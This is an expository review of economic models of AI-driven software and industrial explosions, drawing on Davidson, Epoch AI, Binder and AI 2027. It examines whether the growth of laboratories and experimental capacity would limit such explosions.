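The research group Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing power could stop a software explosion early. It based this on economists' estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US factories is 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, Epoch AI argued, an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

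In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson reconstructs this argument with the CES function. If thinking and computing power have equal weights and the elasticity is about 0.7, an unlimited number of AI researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. The economic estimates he considers give maximum speeds ranging from about twice to about 100 times today's.

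Davidson has several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research:

- In the data behind them, the amount of labour per unit of capital typically varies only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would multiply it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.
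- Most cover short periods, before firms have had time to reorganise around the new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks that fast AI systems could reorganise AI research within days or weeks.
- They imply maximum speeds that he finds implausibly low, given how many ways superintelligent researchers would have to save computing power. For instance, they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

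Davidson also argues that experimental capacity can grow even if the number of chips does not. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on AI of a given capability. A sceptic could answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, and that their number does not grow because the frontier moves too. Davidson responds that near-frontier experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power. If such experiments were essential, progress in AI software should have slowed, and in his view it has not. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, because at zero additional researchers could not have made up for the lost experiments.

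Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the maximum speed is about 32 times today's. Values within this range make little difference until AI has increased research labour about 100,000-fold, so a shortage of computing power might slow only the later stages of an explosion. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without new hardware.

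Some of these arguments also apply to laboratories. In any field, AI could choose better experiments, and the historical estimates cover only small changes. But the argument about cheaper experiments depends on a special feature of AI research: the software is both the product and the thing that researchers test, so every gain in efficiency makes later tests cheaper. A better battery material does not usually make the next battery test cheaper or shorter.

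Reorganisation would also take longer in a laboratory, where someone has to move instruments and adapt buildings. In a related comparison from Forethought, Davidson sees no clear equivalent of running smaller experiments in a washing machine factory. His elasticity range of 0.83 to 1 is therefore a judgement about AI research, and the elasticity could easily be lower in biology or chemistry.

### Models that connect AI to the wider economy

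*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, simulates how AI affects the whole economy. Investment pays for chips, chip factories and data centres, and for research on AI hardware and software. The resulting computing power is used to train and run AI systems, which automate a growing share of tasks. This raises output, and part of the output pays for more AI. Other capital, such as machines and buildings, can also grow, but growing it quickly costs extra.

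An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions in *GATE* and tries to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. This planner has no reason to build a laboratory to discover new medicines or materials, because the discoveries would not raise productivity in the model. Epoch AI omitted productivity growth unrelated to AI, partly to keep the model simple, and states that *GATE* therefore cannot show the effects of other research. A pharmaceutical laboratory could still count as ordinary capital and add to output as a factory does.

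The omission could bias the results in either direction. *GATE* leaves out the additional growth that AI could cause by speeding up medicine, energy research or manufacturing technology, and it also cannot show slow experiments holding that growth back. Rapid growth in a *GATE* simulation comes from more AI labour, better AI and more capital, so it does not depend on how fast the number of laboratories grows.

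*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector can make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips can speed up research on AI software, and better software can help engineers design chips. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

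A simplified calculation shows why links between sectors matter. Suppose each 1 percent improvement in software leads to a 0.8 percent improvement in chips, and each 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a 1.5 percent improvement in software. A 1 percent gain in software then leads, through better chips, to a further software gain of 1.2 percent, and the next gain is larger still. If each 1 percent improvement in chips improved software by only 1.1 percent, the further gain would be 0.88 percent, and later gains would keep shrinking.

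In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

Research capital can enter this model through the economic loop, since some research money could pay for laboratories. Under the lab-equipment specification, laboratories would grow as fast as the economy, so near the singularity they would have to double within weeks and then days, which no builder could achieve. The six-year figure is therefore more plausible if software research drives most of the acceleration than if the loops depend heavily on new laboratories.

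Physical delays also limit how explosive growth can become. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the generation time, the time needed to go around the feedback loop once. If each round takes three months, an 18-month takeoff contains only six rounds, however much AI improves in each one. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Training an AI model can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Each round would take longer if it required a new laboratory.

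The number of AI researchers may also matter less than these models suggest. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard growth models for assuming that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. The article still concludes that automated research will probably produce a technological explosion. The limit on parallel work could be tighter in laboratory science, because researchers also have to share instruments.

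### Why fast AI progress says little about laboratories

Computing power could grow much faster than laboratories. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that worldwide spending on computing power would double about every three years, and that chip performance per dollar would at first do the same. At those rates, the amount of computing power the world buys per year would double about every 18 months.

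US research capital, a poor proxy for the number of laboratories, has grown by only about 5 percent every 18 months. Even if laboratories multiplied several times faster than that, their growth would still be far slower than that of computing power.

Such growth in computing power would show that physical equipment can multiply quickly with enough investment. Chan and colleagues note that leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. But chips are standardised products that a data centre can install by the thousand, and each new generation does more work per chip. Laboratories need many different instruments and trained staff, so the growth rate of computing power is a poor guide to how fast laboratories could expand.

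The models treat experiments as follows:

| Model | What counts as experimental capacity | Whether it can grow | Research outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Computing power for software research, equipment for chip research | Yes, with equipment growing about 17% a year once investment accelerates | AI does not automate it |
| Whitfill and Wu | Computing power or near-frontier experiments | No new hardware during an explosion | None |
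| Forethought | Experiments on AI software | No new chips, but each experiment needs less computing power | None |
| Tadepalli | None, since chips only run AI researchers | No | None |
| *GATE* | Investment in AI hardware and software research | Yes, through investment | None |
| Davidson and colleagues | No separate count of laboratories, but output pays for research | Yes, as output grows | Linked sectors with 5% automation in the simulation |

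A fast takeoff in one of these models mainly shows how quickly thinking could become abundant. A modeller would also need a field's elasticity and the growth rate of its laboratories to find the effect on a laboratory science. With an equipment weight of 0.3, a 10,000-fold increase in research labour could raise the research input about 15-fold if the elasticity is 0.7, or about 630-fold if it is one.

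The delay before new discoveries could also differ between fields. An AI agent can quickly change a program, run it and measure the improvement. Chan and colleagues expect that progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the physical world. They add that even AI systems that are generally more capable than people may not accelerate technology much, because experiments, regulation and new supply chains for specialised materials take time.

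Abundant AI could eventually loosen some of these limits by designing better instruments and directing the construction of new laboratories. The speed of this depends on factories, robots and building work, which models of software progress leave out.

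## Models in which automated industry builds more of itself

Researchers estimate the speed of an industrial explosion by asking how quickly existing factories, mines and power stations could duplicate themselves without human workers. Two recent estimates are about one year, though neither counts laboratories separately.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect automated industry to develop in three stages: AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They call the paper a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

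While people still do the physical work, AI can tell them how to do it better. For example, a worker could wear a camera and a microphone and receive advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. They get this figure by multiplying three gains:

- Workers become about twice as productive, because the best manual workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
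- Better management makes organisations about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over the average firm.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI now does.

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten. These gains probably overlap, since some firms are more productive because they employ better workers or own better machines. But a reader pointed out in the paper's forum discussion that the best workers may be further ahead of the average than Davidson and Hadshar assume.

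In a laboratory, the equivalent would be a one-time gain in experiments per facility, for example because AI helps technicians avoid failed runs.

Once robots can do all manual work, factories can produce the machines and robots that build and run more factories. This copying would probably take a network of factories rather than a single robot. The factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network had duplicated everything in it. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock of robots and other machines would at first double about once a year.

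With nanotechnology, the number of very small machines might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this range on animals, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The estimate could be too fast, because fruit flies can't produce everything in an economy, or too slow, because engineers might eventually design something that reproduces faster than any animal.

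### Estimating the doubling time from factory output

The one-year estimate starts from the ratio of a factory's value to the value of the new machines and buildings it produces each year. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion of them a year can replace itself in a year, and one that produces half as much needs two years.

Davidson and Hadshar report that US manufacturing had $2.6 billion of value added (the value of output minus the cost of purchased materials and services) and $5.4 billion of physical capital in 2022. Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions, because private businesses in the United States own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures. The error does not affect their result, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures. Each dollar of capital produces about 48 cents of value added a year, so manufacturing could replace its capital in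 about two years.

This calculation leaves out compounding and wear. If new machines start making more machines immediately, a growth rate of 48 percent a year doubles the stock in about 1.4 years. If 8 percent of the capital also wears out each year, growth falls to 40 percent and the doubling time rises to about 1.7 years. Two years is therefore a reasonable round number for factories that reinvest everything and build instantly.

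Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster may cost more. The ratio also ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots would probably cost less than human workers, and Davidson and Hadshar think that running factories day and night would more than offset the remaining labour cost. They also suggest that highly capable AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. A two-year doubling time would then fall to between six months and one year.

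Most of the reduction from two years to one therefore comes from better management, which is supported mainly by the gap between average and top firms today. A second method, based on how soon a robot could pay for itself, also gives about a year, but Davidson and Hadshar trust it less. Considering both, they write that the number of robots would probably take a few years to double, not months or decades. The world's robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

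The estimate also assumes that companies reinvest everything they produce. In the forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar note that people currently consume about 80 percent of output and reinvest 20 percent. If that continued, each doubling would take about five times as long, for example five years instead of one.

Manufacturing also cannot reproduce itself alone. It needs mines, railways and power stations, whose capital is not part of the $5.4 trillion. Much of its output is food, clothing and medicine, and the factories that make these are not equipped to make machines. The ratio describes a self-reproducing economy only if capital in the missing industries is about as productive as capital in manufacturing, and if factories can switch to making machines.

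### How learning could shorten the doubling time

Robots may become easier to make as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate of the robot stock will double. To estimate how soon this might happen, they use experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it manufacturers have made so far.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
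|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

The figure for robots comes from an investment firm that did not provide its raw data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

Suppose the number of robots at first doubles in a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued, their number would become infinite after six years. Construction times, energy supplies or the limits of technology would have to slow the process before then.

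Learning matters much less in a short takeoff. If growth speeds up only after the stock of robots has doubled three times, an 18-month takeoff ends before the acceleration begins. Even if the growth rate doubled each time the stock did, the stock would reach four times its original size in 18 months, compared with 2.8 times without learning.

Davidson and Hadshar also assume that total robot research doubles each time the number of robots does. They need this assumption to apply the figure for the whole economy to robots, because that figure comes from work by Bloom and colleagues, who measured cumulative research spending, not units produced. Davidson and Hadshar find the assumption plausible because twice as many robots can supply twice as much data and take part in twice as many experiments.

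Robots are both the product and the test equipment, as software is in AI research. But more robots could run more battery or drug tests only if someone also built laboratories for them to work in.

In the forum discussion, one reader argued that superintelligent AI would need fewer experiments than people and so would follow a steeper experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar replied that if AI learned ten times as much from every robot produced, costs would fall sooner, but each further reduction would still take the same number of doublings. They later accepted that AI might find better ways to organise research, which could look like a permanently steeper curve.

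The argument's main weakness is that each curve describes a particular product or sector, while robot production needs many kinds of capital. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital with a slow experience curve could hold back the rest. If robots halved in cost after every doubling but power stations did so only after ten, the economy would soon have plenty of cheap robots and too little electricity. Research could similarly run short of scientific instruments, whose manufacturers can gain experience only if laboratories order more of them.

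### The von Neumann growth rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, models manufacturing as many industries that supply one another. He uses the US government's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, to calculate the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output.

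The calculation has four steps:

1. For each industry, list the goods it uses up to produce a dollar of output. A carmaker, for example, uses steel and electricity.
2. List the equipment and structures the industry needs to produce a dollar of output per year.
3. Work out how much of this capital wears out annually. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4 percent.
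4. Find the highest growth rate at which the industries together produce enough to cover all these needs and expand their capital.

In the last step, the following equation has to hold for every good:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital stock

As an equation, this is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of each industry and g is the growth rate. The tables A, D and B give the inputs, replacement capital and total capital that each industry needs per dollar of output. Solving the equation gives the maximum growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

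An economy with only two industries shows how this works. One makes machines and the other makes steel:

- Each dollar of new machines uses up 30 cents of steel.
- Machine makers need $1 of machines to produce $1 of new machines a year.
- Steelmakers need $2 of machines to produce $1 of steel a year.
- Ten percent of all machines wear out each year.

Producing $100 of new machines a year takes $30 of steel. The machine makers need $100 of machines and the steelmakers need $60, for a total stock of $160. Of the $100 of new machines, $16 replace worn-out ones and $84 add to the stock. The economy therefore grows by 84/160, or 52.5 percent a year, and doubles in about 1.3 years.

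Growth depends on how machines are divided between the two industries. If each industry started with $80 of machines, the steelmakers would produce more steel than anyone could use. The machine makers would produce only $80 of new machines, and after replacing worn-out machines, the total stock would grow by 40 percent a year. Growth would speed up as the machine makers received a larger share of the new machines.

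Binder does the same calculation for 398 US industries with data from 2017. He adds roads, water systems and public power utilities to the capital that businesses own, which raises the total from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. If labour is free, the results depend on how intensively plants operate:

| Use of existing plants | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
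| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.90 years |
| Round-the-clock staffing, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.82 years |
| Every hour of the week, with no downtime | 1.38 | 0.50 years |

Including the cost of robots and computing hardware lowers the round-the-clock rate from 0.85 to 0.79. Binder expects an autonomous economy to operate somewhere between the last two rows of the table. Machines may wear out faster if they run longer, but this would lower the round-the-clock rate by only about 2.5 percentage points.

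These results also suggest that a tenfold gain from AI-directed workers is optimistic. Running every plant every hour of the week would little more than double the growth rate, so the rest of the gain would have to come from producing much more per machine-hour.

The result does not depend on anything peculiar to American industry, since other industrial countries have similar growth rates. Using less detailed data, Binder finds rates of 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France, and an average of 0.54 after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data appear unreliable.

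Binder's results roughly agree with Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two estimates are not independent, because both rely on US government data about capital and Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with pointing them to the capital-based method. Binder's calculation is the stronger evidence because it includes the mines, power stations and other industries that manufacturing depends on. It also reaches a doubling time of about a year without assuming that AI manages factories better than people do.

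### What the fastest-growing economy produces

An economy that grows at this maximum rate would concentrate on the goods it needs to reproduce itself. Binder calculates the following shares of output after including the cost of robots and computing:

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
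| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Together, these industries would grow from about a tenth of output to more than 60 percent. Making robots would account for only 1.4 percent. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because prices would change as the economy reorganised.

Today's economy is far from this mix. In a follow-up to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that the first doubling of energy production after full automation would take roughly four years.

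People would also want to consume some of the output, which would slow growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. Davidson and Hadshar describe a much larger, fivefold slowdown, mainly because they consider an economy that reinvests only a fifth of its output. Binder thinks companies and countries would reinvest most of their output to keep up with their competitors.

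### Choosing production methods for cheap labour

The calculation so far assumes that robots replace workers but every industry keeps its current methods. Companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital was relatively cheap. In a fully automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital scarce, so different methods would allow faster growth.

Binder considers four changes that need no new technology:

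- Companies stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, canteens and driver's cabs.
- Average plants catch up with part of the lead that the best plants have.
- Builders use cheaper equipment and structures that wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage if the economy doubles every year.
- Industries use more labour and less machinery wherever one can replace the other.

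The first change alone raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88, after accounting for construction delays that AI has already shortened. All four together raise it to about 1.3 or 1.4. Binder is most confident about the savings on offices and other facilities for people. The other gains are more speculative. For instance, the limits on cheaper equipment are engineering guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The estimate for using more labour extrapolates from studies of small wage changes to a collapse in labour costs.

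Binder also looks at how US production methods have changed since 1947. Companies have replaced many workers with machines, which has raised output per worker but also the capital used per unit of output. As a result, the maximum growth rate with free labour has fallen by more than half. If robots are cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery may be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery.

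Allowing a choice among methods from five different years raises the growth rate further. The most cautious version, which compares only goods that Binder can measure in physical units, gives 1.12 a year if companies also stop paying for facilities for people. The most generous version gives up to 1.84. Overall, Binder estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of about four to eight months.

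This range is less certain than the original one-year estimate. Binder could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across different years, and he did not recalculate the effect of resource depletion for the new mix of methods.

Laboratories would get only some of these gains. They could do without offices and use cheaper buildings, and steel and aluminium from low-capital plants would help with construction. But older methods can speed up production only of goods that have changed little since 1947, and DNA sequencers did not exist then. Cheaper equipment might also give less precise measurements. A four-month doubling time for industrial capital is therefore weak evidence that the stock of scientific instruments could double in four months.

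### Why the calculation gives no reason to build laboratories

Binder holds technology fixed apart from the automation of labour. He writes that his calculation "assumes no research at all", and he counts this as a strength. If an economy can manufacture its own workers, it does not need new ideas to grow, so his result does not depend on whether ideas are becoming harder to find.

But in a model without technological progress, laboratories use resources without contributing to growth. In the two-industry economy, a machine in a laboratory cannot make steel or other machines, so the economy grows fastest with no laboratories.

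If the owners kept a constant 5 percent of all machines in laboratories, however, growth would fall only from 52.5 percent to about 49 percent a year. The laboratories would double every 1.4 years, along with everything else.

Binder's calculation largely omits the need to keep paying for research, because the national accounts record most research spending as investment in knowledge, and Binder counts only equipment and structures as capital. The US tables do have an industry for scientific research and development services, and Binder's method would include those services if a manufacturer bought them as an ordinary input.

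The figures still include some laboratories by accident. If a machinery company owns a test laboratory, the building and instruments are part of the company's physical capital. The method counts them as necessary for making machinery, so they grow at the same rate as the company's assembly lines. Government laboratories and public universities are missing because the only public assets Binder adds are roads, water systems and power utilities. The tables therefore don't give a growth rate for the world's laboratories.

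In these estimates, construction, machinery and electronics all expand greatly, so industry could produce many of the things a laboratory needs. The calculation applies less well to other needs, such as purified reagents, living cells and highly specialised detectors. Even when Binder assumes that AI greatly shortens production times, he leaves unchanged the 30 to 60 days that cell cultures need to produce biological drugs.

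Even with a constant share of the new capital, laboratories would double every year only if making more of their specialised equipment were no harder than making more ordinary machinery.

### Bottlenecks hidden inside broad industries

Growth could be slower if one essential product is much harder to scale up than the average product in its industry. A reader of Binder's series suggested advanced computer chips as an example, which depend on complex supply chains and machines with long lead times. Other readers mentioned extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips.

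Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital in the fastest-growing economy, even if they were expensive, and that producers could compensate for long lead times by expanding more. He doubted that chips would be a bottleneck, but had not studied the question in detail and conceded that a shortage could be "hidden within a larger sector".

The data make such a shortage hard to detect. Binder has input data for 398 industries but capital data for only about 70 groups of industries, so each industry gets the average capital needs of its group. For the United States, he finds a growth rate of 0.61 with 398 industries and 0.54 with 45, so greater detail has so far raised the estimate. But a single type of machine could still be a bottleneck, because even 398 industries are too broad to show it.

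This objection is more serious for laboratories than for industry in general, because laboratories need small numbers of many different instruments. In a table that counts dollars, a million dollars' worth of pH meters counts the same as a mass spectrometer of that price, but a chemist who has to identify an unknown compound can't use the pH meters instead.

### Energy and raw materials

Power stations need a lot of capital, so electricity is among the slowest goods to expand. Binder's one-year estimate relies on fossil fuels. He calculates that building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. There is enough coal, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

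Switching to other sources would slow growth. With round-the-clock operation and the cost of robots included, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these maximum rates:

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at current costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Oil and gas with five times the capital costs | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of battery storage | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

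The solar estimate is probably too high for current technology because four hours of storage would not be enough, as Binder has since agreed. In the forum discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's paper, a reader made the related objection that current solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so an economy that runs on them cannot double much faster than that.

Binder responds that panels could be much lighter if they had to last only one year instead of 25. He estimates that within about ten days, such a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to make, even with power lines 1,000 kilometres long. But the design relies on a type of solar cell that manufacturers do not yet produce on a large scale. Engineers would have to develop and test it, so his response depends partly on experimental capacity, which the model leaves out.

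Metals are a smaller problem. As mining companies use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal, which takes more equipment. Binder estimates that this would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings, because mining is a small part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in many electrical uses.

### Whether industry can do without human workers

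The calculation depends on full automation. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that they may be right, but regards this as a question about technology that cannot be answered from input–output tables.

In his view, a few tasks that only people can do would not prevent rapid growth. If people had to do one task in 20, workers from all the other tasks could move into that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. That is a little over four doublings, by which time he expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks.

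Laboratories might reach this limit sooner than factories, whose tasks are more repetitive. If people still had to do a quarter of the work, such as repairing unusual instruments or handling delicate samples, experimental capacity could grow only fourfold before laboratories needed more staff. Even that growth would require technicians replaced by robots to learn the remaining work. A shortage of specialists could slow laboratories while factories continued to double.

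None of this shows how likely an industrial explosion is. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder expects regulation to delay an explosion but thinks at least one country would eventually allow it, because the profits and military advantages would be so large.

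Binder also assumes that developers have already completed the research needed to create AI and robot workers. That research requires physical experiments, including tests of robot hands, motors and batteries. Until it is finished, developers have to rely on laboratories that people build and largely staff, and those laboratories could grow much more slowly than one doubling a year.

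## Whether new capital would go to laboratories

The world's stock of laboratories can grow along with the rest of the economy, or through reallocation, when investors move money or buildings into laboratories from other uses. Laboratories are a small part of all capital, so reallocation could multiply them before the economy has doubled. But investors would have to choose to do this, and in a fast-growing economy, factories and power stations would compete with laboratories for the same builders and machines.

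### How far reallocation can go

Suppose the world has one unit of laboratories, 10 percent of them wear out each year, and the stock grows by 3 percent a year. Investors then have to spend 0.13 units a year, 0.10 on replacements and 0.03 on expansion. Now they raise this spending tenfold, to 1.3 units a year, and keep it there. The stock K changes at this rate:

change in K per year = 1.3 − 0.1 × K

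After t years, K is 13 − 12 × e^(−0.1t). It doubles in about 0.9 years and quadruples in 2.9 years, but takes 8.8 years to reach eight times its original size. It can never pass 13, because 13 units of laboratories lose 1.3 units a year to wear, and replacing that loss uses the whole budget.

| Increase in investment | Time to double | Time to quadruple | Stock after 18 months | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
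| 2-fold | 9.8 years | never | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5-fold | 2.0 years | 7.9 years | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| 10-fold | 0.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.7 | 13 |
| 30-fold | 0.3 years | 0.8 years | 6.3 | 39 |

To get past these limits, investors have to keep raising their spending on laboratories. How long they can do so depends on laboratories' initial share of total investment. If laboratories start with 1 percent, a tenfold increase takes 10 percent of the total, and a hundredfold increase takes all of it. If they start with 4 percent, a tenfold increase takes 40 percent.

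In an economy that doubled every year, laboratories with a constant share would grow to 2.8 times their original size in 18 months, almost the same as with a tenfold increase in spending. After five years, economic growth would have made them 32 times as large, while the tenfold increase in spending would have made them less than six times as large. Reallocation therefore matters most in a short takeoff.

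The example assumes that laboratories open as soon as investors pay for them and that prices stay the same. If a rush of orders doubled the price of instruments and buildings, ten times the money would buy only five times as much, and the first doubling of capacity would take two years.

### Why small industries can expand first

Binder has also modelled how the United States could get from its current mix of industries to the one that would let a fully automated economy double roughly every year.

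The model divides the economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add capital. Consumption can't fall below today's level, and existing foreign trade continues. In the basic version, new capital starts working immediately.

Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months. Construction takes somewhat longer, and energy is the slowest of the industries that are critical for growth. Including the cost of robots, energy output grows as follows:

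| Use of plants | Twofold | Fourfold | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Round the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The later doublings are faster because by then the economy has mostly shifted to the right mix of industries.

Small industries can expand first because the economy's total investment is large compared with their capital. Suppose an economy adds 10 units of capital a year. If an industry received all of this investment, it could double its capital in about five weeks if it started with one unit, but would need two years if it started with 20. The machinery and metals industries are small today compared with what rapid growth would require. Energy production is already a large part of the economy, and power stations need a lot of capital for each unit of output.

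Since laboratories are also small, they could in principle expand as early as machinery does. This is an inference, because the planner in Binder's model has no reason to build laboratories. Construction expands more slowly than machinery, so instruments might arrive before the buildings to put them in.

A large laboratory programme would compete directly with new factories, because both need the products of the industries that make capital goods. With plants running round the clock, energy output doubles in 3.8 years if people save 30 percent of the economy's output and in 2.6 years if they save half. Saving more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, because the capital goods industries are then already expanding as fast as they can.

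### Reusing existing buildings and machines

The United States has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder tested whether the planner could speed up the transition by dismantling some of this capital and using its parts elsewhere. Even if no parts were wasted, energy output would double only a few months sooner. Most existing capital produces things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Postponing purchases of durable goods such as cars hardly helps either, because they make up less than 2 percent of consumption.

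*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more optimistic about reuse. In the scenario, superintelligent AI directs the conversion of existing factories to robot production. This is modeled on the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, but the conversion goes about five times faster. *AI 2027* adds in a note that the young robot economy benefits greatly from goods and equipment it can take from the human economy, and that this advantage fades as the robot economy grows.

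These views are compatible, because Binder asks how long a whole country's energy output takes to double, while *AI 2027* describes a small robot economy next to a much larger human one. A few percent of a country's existing capital could be a large addition to a small industry, even though it would do little for the country as a whole.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder points out that many offices and shops would no longer be needed once AI had replaced the people who work in them. If a country had 20 times as much office space as laboratory space, converting a twentieth of the offices into laboratories would double its laboratory space. The converted rooms would still need ventilation, power and instruments, so experimental capacity would grow by less than laboratory space.

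### Why a planner might build factories first

Even a planner who cares only about laboratories might build factories first. Binder's model relies on an economic result called the turnpike theorem. Over a long enough period, the quickest way to get a large amount of almost any product is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end, just as a driver on a long trip saves time by detouring to a motorway.

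Suppose a planner has one unit of automated machines and wants as many laboratories as possible in five years. The machines can either copy themselves, doubling every year, or build laboratories at the same pace. If they build laboratories from the start, the planner ends up with about 3.5 units of laboratories. If they copy themselves for the first three and a half years and then build laboratories, the planner ends up with almost 12.

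This advantage disappears over short periods. With only 18 months available, the planner should switch to laboratories after about three weeks. The planner should also switch earlier if it wants results along the way. To run the most experiments over the full five years, it should switch after about two years. If discoveries made the factories more productive, the best time to switch would be even sooner.

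Investment decisions also matter more for laboratories than for self-copying industry. In a simplified version of his model, Binder assumes that investors put 13 percent of US output into fully automated industry every year, and finds that total output doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 percent. Cutting investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because automated industry reinvests everything it produces and soon supplies most of its own growth. Laboratories do not build more laboratories, so halving the money for new ones halves the number that builders can complete.

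### What AI 2027 assumes

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 "for the new factories and labs". An AI plans production there, governments waive regulations, and investors contribute trillions of dollars. Most of the new manufacturing capacity builds more manufacturing capacity, while some makes consumer goods and weapons. The scenario gives no figure for laboratories' share. These priorities resemble those of Binder's planner, although here military competition drives the expansion.

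By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. Their economy would double in about a year in isolation, and trade with the human economy makes it double faster. One argument for this pace is based on how quickly a factory can produce its own weight in goods. Tesla's Shanghai factory probably weighs less than a million tons, and it makes about 750,000 cars a year, which together weigh 1.5 million tons. But the factory assembles steel and parts that other companies make, and cars cannot do the work of presses or assembly robots. The comparison is even less informative about laboratories, because the weight of a microscope has little to do with how hard it is to make.

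The robot figure is also ambitious. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that companies made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. To reach a million a month by the end of 2028, production would have to double every four to five months. Epoch AI considers even the six-month figure unreliable because it starts from a small base. However, the figure in *AI 2027* includes robots of other shapes, and Epoch AI assumes that human managers and engineers run the expansion. If the robots came later than in the scenario, the laboratories they help build probably would too.

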